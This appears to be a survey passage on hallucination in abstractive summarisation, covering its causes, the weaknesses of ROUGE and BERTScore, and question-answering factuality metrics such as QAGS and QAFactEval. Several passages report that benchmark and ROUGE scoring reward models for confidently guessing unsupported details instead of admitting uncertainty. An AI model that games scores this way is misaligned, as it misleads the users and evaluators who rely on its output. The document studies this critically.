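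*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) found more errors in image captions and table descriptions where entropy was higher, meaning the model was less certain which word came next. In the captions, Xiao and Wang checked verbs such as "holding" and "eating" against the picture. Depending on the model, 0% to 3% of the verbs were wrong when entropy was at most 0.8, and 22% to 44% were wrong when it was above 4. For tables, people judged 99.0% of the sentences faithful in the 5% with the lowest average entropy, but only 41.3% in the 5% with the highest.

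Entropy can be high because several words would be equally good, or because the model has not learned enough to choose between them. To separate these causes, Xiao and Wang trained several copies of each captioning model. The average entropy within a copy measures the first, and disagreement between copies measures the second. Disagreement correlated more strongly with hallucination (0.27 to 0.36, compared with 0.13 to 0.30 for average entropy), but all these correlations are weak. High-entropy sentences describing tables were also much less fluent, so entropy may indicate poor output in general.

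Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, measured the entropy of two summarisation models at each token of the 500 annotated references from the XSum study. In one model, entropy averaged 3.11 at the first token of an unsupported passage and 2.39 at supported tokens. In the other, it averaged 4.20 compared with 3.7 or 3.8 (the paper's text and appendix give different figures). Later tokens in the unsupported passages had about the same entropy as supported ones; the rest of a name, for example, is easy to predict once it has begun.

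Journalists wrote these references, so the result shows that the models were uncertain where a journalist had added something. It is less direct evidence about what happens when a model adds something itself.

Van der Poel and colleagues then changed how the program selects words. Pointwise mutual information measures how much the source D raises the probability of a word:

PMI(yₜ; D) = log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, D) − log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

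The second probability comes from a language model that does not see the source. A word that is likely with or without the source gets a score near 0, while a word that only the source makes likely gets a high score. Because using this measure everywhere lowered the quality of the summaries, they applied part of it only when entropy reached a threshold τ:

score(yₜ) = log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, D) − λ · log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) if H ≥ τ

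score(yₜ) = log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, D) if H < τ

Suppose "Jack" has a probability of 0.4 with or without the article, while "Lam" has a probability of 0.2 with it and 0.001 without it. Ordinary selection picks "Jack". With λ = 0.13, close to one of the settings in the experiment, and a threshold low enough for the correction to apply, "Jack" scores −0.80 and "Lam" −0.71, so the program picks "Lam".

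With the correction, one automatic factuality score rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for a Transformer trained only on XSum and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART, but another fell for both models. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the first score more because its detector was built for XSum, but no human judged the summaries. The correction also lowered the scores of words that annotators had marked as unsupported, though this is weak evidence because the researchers had chosen λ and τ on the same 500 summaries, partly to produce that effect. In one of their examples, an article about the death of a motorcyclist, the correction changed "the death of a man" to a crash that "killed a couple".

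In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (2024), Chae, Choi and colleagues suspect that the article's topic triggers unsupported words. They therefore compare a word's probability given the article with its probability given only the topic, and report more faithful summaries on XSum. For models of this period, the link between entropy and hallucination is well documented, but there is less evidence that correcting for how probable a word is without the article removes much unsupported content.

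### Errors that build on earlier errors

During training, a decoder predicts each word from the previous words of the reference summary, but in use it predicts from its own previous words, which may be wrong. Researchers call this difference exposure bias. A model that has seen only correct beginnings may rely too much on the words it has already written and too little on the source.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this in translation from German to English. They trained models on medical texts, then tested them on medical texts and four other kinds of text, including film subtitles and the Koran. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, a model translated a sentence that means "We found him" as "Do not pass it", and a warning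 against listening to deniers as "Do not drive or use machines."

Their intervention was minimum risk training. The model generates several candidate translations ỹ of a source x, and training lowers the expected difference Δ between these candidates and the reference y:

R = Σ P(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y)

Training the model on whole sentences it had generated lowered its hallucination rate on unfamiliar kinds of text from 35% to 29% in one version and from 33% to 26% in another. On medical texts, the rate was only 1–2% before this training.

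In a second test, Wang and Sennrich compared the probability of each correct translation with that of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the ordinary model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. This helps explain the errors, because after a wrong start the later probabilities would do little to penalise an unrelated sentence. Minimum risk training widened the gap in probability at later words.

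This is good evidence that exposure bias contributes to hallucination in translation, although minimum risk training also replaced a word-level loss with a sentence-level one, which could have helped in other ways. Exposure bias explains less about hallucination in summaries. The models in the XSum study were tested on the same kind of article they were trained on, and still hallucinated in over 70% of summaries. Their errors were mostly wrong details in otherwise relevant sentences. Minimum risk training might even make these errors worse, since it rewards similarity to reference summaries that themselves contain unsupported details.

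### Joining source sentences wrongly

The causes described so far mainly explain extrinsic hallucinations. Intrinsic ones often arise when a summariser combines material from different parts of the source. Goyal and Durrett examined summaries from ten models trained on CNN/DailyMail, whose references are more reliable than XSum's. Only 14% of the summaries contained errors. Most of the errors were intrinsic, and the main causes were shortening a sentence or fusing two. According to one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. In BART's summaries of XSum articles, by contrast, 60% of the errors were extrinsic.

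Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, looked at fused sentences only. They collected 500 from five summarisers trained on CNN/DailyMail and 100 from the references, and about four crowdworkers judged each one. They found 38.3% of the summarisers' sentences unfaithful, compared with 11.6% of those in the references. The risk depended on how the sentence combined its sources:

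| Method of fusion | Faithful |
|---|---|
| Joining parts of similar length from two sentences | 82.6% |
| Joining a longer part to a shorter one | 69.4% |
| Replacing a pronoun or description with another from the second sentence | 53.1% |
| Any other method | 25.2% |

The pointer-generator mostly joined parts end to end and was the most faithful of the five, with 76.9% of its fused sentences judged faithful.

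These are correlations. Lebanoff and colleagues did not compare fused sentences with sentences made from a single source sentence, and the crowdworkers often disagreed. The last row may also include errors other than fusion errors. A program guessed which two source sentences each summary sentence came from, and in that row its choices covered only 27% of the summary sentences' content, so some of the rest may have been invented.

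*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) tested whether a model needed two source sentences to predict its next word, by giving it only parts of the source. In 16.7% of the cases examined in CNN/DailyMail and 6.0% in XSum, a pair of sentences raised the probability of the model's next word by at least 0.5 compared with any single sentence. Most of these cases came at the start of a summary, where the model was still selecting its subject, so true fusion of two sentences was rarer than these figures. The experiment did not measure whether the combined content was faithful to the source.

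*Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* comes closest to testing the cause. It changed the input so that related items were closer together and had more context, and the summaries then contained fewer intrinsic hallucinations. The problem is likely to remain in newer models because combining information is part of summarising. However, none of these studies included newer models.

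### Which causes remain in current language models

Current language models do not learn to summarise mainly from references like XSum's, so unsupported content in references should matter less as a cause of hallucination. Developers also train many of these models on their own output by reinforcement learning, which should reduce exposure bias. Current models still add unsupported content, as GPT-5 did in Ding and colleagues' dataset, but less often than older summarisers.

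The training objective still matters because language models learn from large collections of text before they learn to follow instructions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that this first stage leads to errors even if every training text is correct. They link writing a statement to the easier task of recognising whether one is valid.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The test for the easier task contains equal numbers of valid statements and random errors. The model can serve as a classifier for this test if one counts a statement as valid whenever its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a lower limit:

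error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the true frequencies, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after the first stage of training. The middle term is also small for facts such as birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. A model that misclassifies 30% of statements about birthdays should therefore generate wrong birthdays almost 60% of the time. Arbitrary facts like these follow no pattern a model could learn, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

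Later training could teach a model to admit when it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", while a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

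The proof by Kalai and colleagues covers models that use retrieved documents, but most of their examples are questions that a model must answer from memory. A summariser has an easier task because the source contains what it needs, so it can write "Lam" without guessing a first name. The same incentive would apply to summarisers if the people or programs that grade summaries rewarded specific details without checking them against the source. Kalai and colleagues did not test their theory of these incentives on summaries.

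They do cite an experiment that resembles the one on training dynamics, in which Gekhman and colleagues (2024) trained language models further on information that was new to the models. Hallucinations became rarer at first, then more frequent as training continued.

Stored knowledge can also compete with the source. Researchers test this by giving a model a text that contradicts what it has learned, then asking a question about the text. Because they control the text, they can attribute any change in the answers to it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single text in 94% to 100% of cases. It also cites a finding that, in over 60% of cases, placing an unrelated passage before the question made six language models abandon answers they otherwise gave correctly.

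Other tests show that a model's stored knowledge still has some influence on its answers. In *Task Matters* (2025), models performed worse when a text contradicted their knowledge, even on tasks where they should have used only the text. These experiments tested question answering, but a summary of a long article contains many claims, so even rare lapses into stored knowledge could affect a fair number of summaries.

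Selecting words by mutual information is also used with current models. *CoCoA* (2025) runs a language model twice, once with the document and once with only the instruction to summarise, and chooses words using the difference between the two sets of probabilities. It reports better summaries on XSum and CNN/DailyMail. These gains suggest that the probabilities a model assigns without the document still affect its summaries when it has the document.

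Researchers have begun to look for the parts of a network that determine whether its output follows the source or stored knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes two ways, both from earlier work, that a network can lose information from the source. Attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, may fail to retain what they copied from the source. Feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, may then overwrite that information with stored knowledge.

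An early study found some attention heads that promote the source text and others that promote the model's stored knowledge. Strengthening the first kind could make summaries more faithful if those heads always favoured the source, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports later work in which heads switched roles after a slight change in how strongly the text contradicted the model's knowledge. Adjusting a single head may therefore make a model follow one text more closely and another less closely.

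## Why ROUGE does not detect unsupported content

Most papers on summarisation report ROUGE, the word-overlap score that rose during BART's training on XSum while errors became more common. Chin-Yew Lin published it in 2004 as a quick way to estimate how closely a system's summary resembles a reference summary written by a person. The score is calculated without the source, so unsupported content lowers it only if that content makes the summary less like the reference.

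### How ROUGE works

ROUGE counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. For a summary S and a reference R, the number of matches is a sum over every n-gram g:

matches = Σ min(count of g in S, count of g in R)

Taking the smaller count stops a summary from gaining by repeating a word. Precision is the share of the summary's n-grams that match, and recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that match. The usual score, F1, combines the two:

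ROUGE-n = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × matches ÷ (n-grams in S + n-grams in R)

ROUGE-L replaces the matches with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps:

ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS(S, R) ÷ (words in S + words in R)

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) illustrates the weakness of scores such as ROUGE with the sentences "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and "I am not writing ...". Suppose the first is the reference and the source supports it. The second has eight words, seven of which match the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 7 ÷ (8 + 7) = 0.93. The word "not" breaks up only one of the reference's six word pairs, "am writing". The other five match, so ROUGE-2 is 2 × 5 ÷ (7 + 6) = 0.77.

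A true paraphrase, "In Vancouver I draft my article", shares four words with the reference and only one pair, "in Vancouver". It scores lower on all three measures:

| Summary | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am not writing my paper in Vancouver" | No | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| "In Vancouver I draft my article" | Yes | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

### Comparison with the reference instead of the source

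A low ROUGE score is poor evidence of an error. A correct point that the reference leaves out lowers a summary's precision as much as an invented point of the same length. This happens often, because people summarise the same text differently. *References Matter* (2025) compares human summaries of the same document in three datasets and reports average ROUGE-L scores of only 25 to 29 out of 100.

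The choice of reference also affects which summariser appears better. SummEval drew one human summary per document at random, ranked 20 summarisers by their ROUGE scores against this set, and repeated this 100 times. Kendall's coefficient between the rankings averaged only 0.51 for ROUGE-1 and 0.56 for ROUGE-2.

*Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) reports a small comparison of a BART model trained on CNN/DailyMail and a PEGASUS model trained on XSum, using 50 articles from each dataset. On XSum, PEGASUS had a ROUGE-1 of 48 and BART had 20. On CNN/DailyMail, BART had 39 and PEGASUS had 20. BART copied more on both datasets, with 97% of its words coming from the source, compared with 68% and 75% for PEGASUS. Copied words can still form a false sentence, but the reversal in ROUGE scores suggests that they mainly reflected how well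 each model had learned the style of the references.

### Equal weight for every word

Adding "not" to the Vancouver sentence reverses its meaning but lowers its ROUGE-1 score no more than adding any other unmatched word. As Wang and colleagues point out, a small change that causes a serious error can have little effect on the score when most of the words still match.

The London mayor summaries from the XSum study show the same problem. Maynez and colleagues give these scores, out of 100:

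| System | Content of the summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertS2S | Zac Goldsmith will contest the election (faithful) | 66.7 | 40.0 | 51.9 |
| TConvS2S | The same, but calls him a "former" candidate | 50.0 | 26.7 | 37.5 |
| PtGen | "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" is the new mayor | 45.7 | 6.1 | 28.6 |
| GPT | "Zac Goldwin" wants to be Labour's candidate in 2016 | 42.4 | 25.8 | 36.4 |
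| TranS2S | "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is a candidate | 35.3 | 12.5 | 23.5 |

The only faithful summary has the highest scores, but the other scores do not reflect how serious the errors are. PtGen's summary invents both a politician and an election result, yet its ROUGE-1 is only 4.3 points below that of TConvS2S's summary, which contains one wrong description. The summary about the fictitious Zac Goldwin scores almost as high as TConvS2S's on ROUGE-2.

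Small changes to the faithful summary illustrate the equal weighting. Replacing "Goldsmith" with "Goldwin" would lower its ROUGE-1 from 66.7 to 59.3 and its ROUGE-2 from 40.0 to 32.0. Replacing "the" with "a" before "London mayoral election" would lower both scores by the same amounts. With the wrong name, the summary would still score higher than the other four.

### Credit for matching unsupported references

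The reference for this article includes the year 2016, which the article does not support. BertS2S's summary omits the year. Adding it would make the summary unfaithful under the strict definition but would raise its scores:

| Version of BertS2S's summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No year | 66.7 | 40.0 |
| "2016", as in the reference | 71.4 | 53.8 |
| A wrong year | 64.3 | 38.5 |

A correct guess raises ROUGE-1 by 4.8 points and a wrong one lowers it by 2.4, so guessing raises the average score if the model is right more than a third of the time. For ROUGE-2, the threshold is a tenth. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar incentive to guess in question-answering benchmarks.

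Katwe and colleagues note that ROUGE gives credit when a summary and its reference agree on content that is missing from the source. Most of the XSum references in the study contained unsupported words, so models have many opportunities to gain credit this way. This helps explain why training on references with unsupported content raised the word overlap of Cao and colleagues' models while making their entities less accurate.

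### BERTScore and the correlations with human judgement

BERTScore was an attempt to give credit for paraphrase. It represents each word by a contextual embedding, a vector that a language model computes from the word and its surroundings. Two words with similar meanings in similar contexts should have similar vectors. If rᵢ is the vector of a reference word and sⱼ that of a summary word, then:

recall = average over reference words of the highest cos(rᵢ, sⱼ) for any summary word

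precision = average over summary words of the highest cos(rᵢ, sⱼ) for any reference word

The cosine (cos) is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. BERTScore combines precision and recall into F1 as ROUGE does. In the Vancouver paraphrase, BERTScore can now give credit for the similarity of "draft" to "writing" and of "article" to "paper".

Maynez and colleagues compared ROUGE, BERTScore and two metrics that do use the source with their annotators' judgements. One of the two generates questions from the summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. The other is the probability, according to an NLI model, that the article entails the summary. The table gives the absolute values of Spearman's coefficients:

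| Metric | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

On the scale that Maynez and colleagues use, ROUGE and BERTScore correlate very weakly with faithfulness, and entailment correlates moderately. Using the source is not enough by itself, because question answering also uses it and had the weakest correlation. In one summary, a coal mine collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The question generated from this summary was what type of mine had collapsed, and the article gave the same answer, "coal", so the metric did not detect the error.

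BERTScore did no better than ROUGE-1 because contextual embeddings address only paraphrase. The metric still compares the summary with the reference, so repeating the reference's unsupported content can raise the score, and including supported content that the reference omits can lower it. Embeddings may even hide some errors, because names and numbers that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. A wrong name can therefore get partial credit from BERTScore where ROUGE-1 would give none.

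XSum's references make it a particularly hard test. Wang and colleagues found that ROUGE-1's Pearson correlation with human judgements was 0.29 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.13 on XSum, while BERTScore's correlation was 0.28 and 0.03 respectively. The summarisers also differed between the two datasets, so the references may not explain the whole difference.

Averaging over many summaries did not make ROUGE a reliable guide to faithfulness in the XSum study either. BertS2S had both the highest ROUGE-1 and the most faithful summaries, but the order of the other three systems was reversed:

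| System | Average ROUGE-1 | Faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|
| BertS2S | 38.4 | 26.9% |
| TranS2S | 32.3 | 20.7% |
| TConvS2S | 30.9 | 21.5% |
| PtGen | 30.0 | 24.7% |

The ROUGE differences among the last three were not statistically significant, so the reversal may be due to chance. Even so, someone choosing among them by ROUGE would have picked the least faithful one.

### The case for keeping ROUGE

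ROUGE can still help measure content selection, or whether a summary includes what a person considered important. A metric that uses only the source cannot measure this. Maynez and colleagues point out that a system could score well on an entailment metric by copying the first sentence of every article, because an article always entails its own sentences.

Without its opening sentence, the London article begins with a sentence about an MP who was "honoured" to win 70% of the votes in an online primary. That sentence would be a faithful summary, but it would deserve low ROUGE scores because it names neither the MP nor the office he is seeking. The only word it shares with the reference is "the", so its ROUGE-1 would be about 10 and its ROUGE-2 would be 0.

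Maynez and colleagues therefore recommend using entailment together with a reference-based measure such as ROUGE. This supports reporting ROUGE alongside a factuality metric, but not treating a higher ROUGE score as evidence of fewer hallucinations. Even for judging content selection, a single reference reflects only one person's view of what matters. On SummEval, *References Matter* found that ROUGE needed five to ten references per document to rank summarisers as consistently as BERTScore did with one, at least when each summary was given its highest score across the references.

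### ROUGE on summaries by language models

ROUGE appears to be even less informative about summaries by large language models. For *References Matter*, three master's students rated summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres. Four models from 2024 or earlier wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the rest. ROUGE correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings of individual summaries by the models, and less than it did for the older summarisers in SummEval. Adding references did not strengthen the correlation.

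One reason is that the language models' summaries were about as good as the references. On consistency with the source, human-written summaries averaged 4.48 out of 5, while the models ranged from 4.14 for a small Llama 3 model to 4.61 for GPT-4o. The Llama 3 model had the lowest consistency rating of the four models but the highest ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. When a summary is already as accurate as the reference, making it more similar to the reference does not necessarily improve it. The narrow range of ratings also makes it harder for any metric to correlate strongly with them.

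Overlap scores can also distort research on hallucination detectors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) studied detectors for question answering. Researchers had often tested these detectors by using overlap with a reference answer to decide whether each answer was correct, which made the detectors look better than they were. Every detector performed much worse when the answers were assessed instead by an LLM judge that had been checked against human judgements. Summaries can be worded in more ways than short answers, so overlap is unlikely to provide better labels for them.

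Researchers still use ROUGE widely. *References Matter* surveyed summarisation papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 79% used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore. Habit seems to be part of the reason. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) examined 102 papers from 2023 that evaluated text generation systems. They found that 77% of the uses of a metric had no stated reason, and another 10% were justified only by following earlier work.

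Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* that ROUGE and BERTScore still dominated the automatic evaluation of summaries in papers from 2020 to 2025. In a sample of 50 papers on text generation, researchers stated which quality ROUGE was supposed to measure in only 11% of its mentions, and never did so for BERTScore. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping ROUGE as a baseline for coverage and adding a metric designed for consistency or factuality. Few researchers had done so. SummaC, the most common specialised factuality metric, appeared in only 28 of the study's 3,334 papers, about 730 of which were on summarisation.

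## QAGS and the metrics that check a summary by asking questions

If a source supports a summary, a question about the summary's content should have the same answer in both texts. In 2020, Wang and colleagues used this idea to build QAGS (Question Answering and Generation for Summarization), a metric that needs no reference summary. Its questions concern particular people, numbers and events, so a single wrong name can change an answer even when most of the summary's words are right.

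### How QAGS works

In principle, the score is an average over every question q that one could ask about a summary S of a source D:

score = E [ sim( p(a | q, D), p(a | q, S) ) ], with q drawn from p(q | S)

Here p(q | S) is the probability of question q given the summary S. The probability of answer a to that question is p(a | q, D) given the source D, and p(a | q, S) given the summary. The function sim measures how similar these two sets of answer probabilities are. E is the expected value of that similarity, an average that gives likelier questions more weight.

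No program can go through every possible question, and a random sample would have to be large to give a stable estimate. QAGS therefore uses only the most probable questions and the most probable answer to each:

1. A language-processing program picks ten named entities and noun phrases from the summary as candidate answers.
2. A BART model trained on questions about CNN articles writes ten questions for each candidate, 100 in all.
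3. A filter removes duplicates, very short questions and questions that the answering model cannot answer from the summary. It keeps the 20 most probable of the rest.
4. A BERT model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary. It copies its answer from the text or reports that there is none.
5. The program compares each pair of answers by token F1 and averages the results.

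Token F1 is the ROUGE-1 formula applied to two short answers, so it equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a report of a rugby league match in which Leeds beat Castleford. In the article, Joel Moon scored his first try of the season, Ryan Hall went to the sin-bin for the first time in his career, and Leeds extended their unbeaten run against Castleford to six matches. In the summary, Kevin Sinfield scored the try and Hall was "sent to Leeds Rhino".

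| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the summary | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scored their first try of the season? | Joel Moon | Kevin Sinfield | 0 |
| Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time? | None | Ryan Hall | 0 |
| How many matches did they win? | Six matches | Six matches | 1 |

With only these three questions, the summary's score is (0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. It deserves a low score. The third question is inaccurate, since an unbeaten run can include draws, but its answers match because the model found the same number in both texts.

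Comparing answers by the words they share can score a wrong answer too high or a correct one too low. In another example, the article gives the name of a man who attacked people in London as Usman Khan, and the summary gives it as Faisal Khan. The names share one word out of two, so the wrong name scores 0.5. In a third example, about mummified ibises in Egypt, the question was where the birds were found. The model's answer was "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary. Both are correct, but they score 0 because they have no words in common.

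The wording of a question can also determine whether the answer from the article matches the summary. When a question about the ibises began "Archaeologists have used what", the model answered "hatchery structures" from the article, which did not match. It gave the matching answer, "DNA samples", when the question began "What are archeologists using".

### How well QAGS agreed with people

To validate the metric, Wang and colleagues collected judgements of 235 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and 239 summaries of XSum articles, each set from a single summariser. Three crowdworkers read each summary and judged whether each sentence was consistent with the article. A summary's human score was the share of its sentences that the majority judged consistent.

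On CNN/DailyMail, QAGS had a Pearson correlation of 0.545 with these scores, compared with 0.177 for ROUGE-2 and 0.297 for the best of the other metrics. On XSum, QAGS had only 0.175, compared with 0.132 for ROUGE-1 and 0.090 for ROUGE-2. Squaring these correlations shows that QAGS accounts for about 30% of the variation in the scores on CNN/DailyMail and 3% on XSum. With 239 summaries, the XSum correlations have a standard error of about 0.06, so the lead over ROUGE-1 could easily be due to chance.

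The XSum test was also easier than it looks. Wang and colleagues put the reference sentence back at the top of the article, for both the crowdworkers and QAGS, because the crowdworkers struggled to identify errors without it. A first name or a year that appears only in that sentence therefore counts as supported, but it would count as an extrinsic hallucination in the XSum study by Maynez and colleagues.

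More questions improved the correlation, mainly on CNN/DailyMail:

| Questions per summary | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.416 | 0.156 |
| 10 | 0.412 | 0.155 |
| 20 | 0.545 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 0.579 | 0.177 |

A one-sentence XSum summary contains few candidate answers, and many of the questions generated from it were rewordings of one another. This may be why further questions added so little on XSum.

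Wang and colleagues checked 400 of the XSum questions and their answers by hand. About 9% of the questions were nonsensical. The model answered 1.75% of the questions wrongly when given the summary, but 32.5% when given the article. For another 8%, both answers were correct but worded too differently for token F1 to match them.

A better answering model did not help, even though a third of the source answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues tried three versions of BERT, whose F1 on a standard question-answering test ranged from 76 to 84. On CNN/DailyMail, the weakest version gave a correlation of 0.552 and the strongest gave 0.514. The question generator mattered somewhat more, as the weakest one they tried lowered the correlation from 0.545 to 0.479.

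### Why a similar method failed in the XSum study

Maynez and colleagues suggest three reasons why their version of this method had a correlation of only 0.044 with faithfulness.

One problem is that the question generator had learned from text written by people but had to work on the output of summarisers. Another is that a summary with hallucinated content leads to questions with hallucinated content, which the answering model may still answer "correctly" from the article. Finally, matching answers are poor evidence of support when the summary is a single, highly compressed sentence, because a match on one detail does not show whether the rest is supported. One unfaithful summary was about a "Star Wars actor James Davis" who said he was "locked in a caravan". The question was who had said he was locked in a caravan, and the article gave the expected answer, "Davis".

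The small number of questions probably made this worse. Maynez and colleagues generated 3,704 questions for 2,500 summaries, about 1.5 each, whereas QAGS uses 20. With one or two questions, a summary's score depends almost entirely on which detail the generator picked. They also left the reference sentence out of the article. Only 19% to 23% of the questions had matching answers, whichever system wrote the summaries, so the scores did little to separate better systems from worse ones.

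### FEQA and QuestEval

Durmus, He and Diab (2020) developed a similar metric, FEQA, at about the same time. FEQA masks a noun phrase or name in a summary sentence and turns the rest into a question. For example, masking "1958" in "Sally was born in 1958" gives "When was Sally born?" A model then answers the question from the source only, and FEQA compares the answer with the masked words. QAGS instead compares the model's answer from the source with its answer from the summary, so a misreading of the summary can also affect the score.

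One summary sentence listed Dean Marney and Steven Reid as footballers who could return for a match. FEQA produced the clumsy question "Who and Steven Reid could return for the premier league match?" The answer from the source was "Ross Wallace", which exposed the error.

Durmus and colleagues tested FEQA on sentences that were not simply copied from the source. Its Pearson correlation with human judgements was 0.32 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum. The other metrics they tried compared each summary with the source rather than a reference, but none had a significant correlation on XSum, where the test used only 286 sentences.

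In a sample of 100 questions, 94% were mostly grammatical and correct, but the answering model behaved as it should on only 78%. Most of its errors were in judging whether the source contained an answer. Token F1 caused further errors. If articles are ignored, it gives "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump" a score of 0.5, the same score it gives "Usman Khan" and "Faisal Khan", who are different people.

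Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions drawn from the source. The metric has two parts, which it combines in the same way that ROUGE combines precision and recall:

precision = average, over questions from the summary, of F1(answer from the source, expected answer)

recall = Σ W(q) · P(the summary answers q) ÷ Σ W(q), summed over questions from the source

The weight W(q) is an estimate of a question's importance, which a classifier learns from whether human-written summaries answer such questions. Precision, like QAGS, measures how well the source supports the summary. Recall measures how much of the important content the summary includes, regardless of whether its answers are right. In one example, a guard slips at Buckingham Palace, but a summary wrongly places the fall at St James's Palace. The summary still answers the question of where it happened, so only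 precision can penalise the error.

Combining the two parts means that a fuller summary can outscore a more faithful one. Suppose one summary has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.3, while another has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 0.6. The first scores 0.46 and the second 0.65. The effect also appears in the correlations with human judgements that Scialom and colleagues report:

| Questions used | Consistency, SummEval | Relevance, SummEval | Consistency, XSum summaries from the QAGS study |
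|---|---|---|---|
| From the summary only | 0.465 | 0.222 | 0.327 |
| From the source only | 0.305 | 0.376 | 0.139 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.392 | 0.290 |

Adding questions from the source made QuestEval better at measuring relevance but worse at measuring consistency, so its precision score alone is the better choice for detecting unsupported content.

In the same experiments, a reimplementation of QAGS had a correlation of only 0.204 with consistency on SummEval. QuestEval's precision score follows nearly the same steps with different models and reached 0.465, so the result depends heavily on which models are used.

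### Which components matter

In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked for the best component at each step, measuring balanced accuracy on the six annotated datasets that Laban and colleagues had collected. Their best combination, also called QAFactEval, takes all noun phrases as candidate answers. A BART model trained to turn statements into questions generates the questions, and an Electra model answers them.

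QAFactEval also replaces token F1 with a model trained on people's ratings of how well two answers match. It discards a question as faulty if the summary does not answer it, and scores the question 0 if the source does not answer it.

Fabbri and colleagues then changed one component at a time:

| Component | Change | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full metric | 77.5% |
| Candidate answers | Named entities only | 66.4% |
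| | Longest possible noun phrases | 75.7% |
| Question generator | T5 trained on questions about Wikipedia | 67.0% |
| | A larger T5 trained on nine datasets | 74.9% |
| Answering model | Four alternatives | 75.7–77.4% |
| Answer comparison | Exact match | 68.4% |
| | Token F1 | 71.7% |
| Answerability checks | No check against the summary | 73.8% |
| | No check against the source | 72.1% |
| | Neither | 67.4% |

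The largest loss came from restricting the candidates to named entities. A summary contained only about three named entities on average, compared with more than ten candidates under the other methods, so the questions left many errors unchecked.

The weaker question generator hurt performance almost as much. Its questions averaged about 10 tokens, and 47% of their words were new. BART's questions averaged 17 tokens with 20% new words, which made them clumsier but easier to answer. According to one summary, the former footballer Paul Merson was unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. A third generator produced the fluent question "What is Paul Merson not happy with?" The model's answer, "he shouldn't have been in the squad", scored 0.30 although the summary was right. BART's question was "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", and the answer,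 "Townsend's call-up", scored 1.

The check against the source matters most for intrinsic hallucinations, where the right words appear in the wrong relation. In the rugby example, a model that had to name someone "sent to Leeds Rhino" might well pick Ryan Hall, since in the article he is sent to the sin-bin. The answers would then match, so the error would score 1. But the check can cause false alarms. One summary correctly said that a band would perform two shows, but the model found no answer in the article to "Who will perform two shows?" The question scored 0, although the model's best guess, "Twisted Sister", would have scored 0.80.

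Changing the answering model made little difference, as in the QAGS experiments. But the original Electra model still decided whether the source contained an answer, so the alternatives could change only the answers to questions it had marked as answerable. The method therefore seems to fail less often at finding an answer that is in the source than at choosing what to ask, phrasing the question and recognising that the source has no answer.

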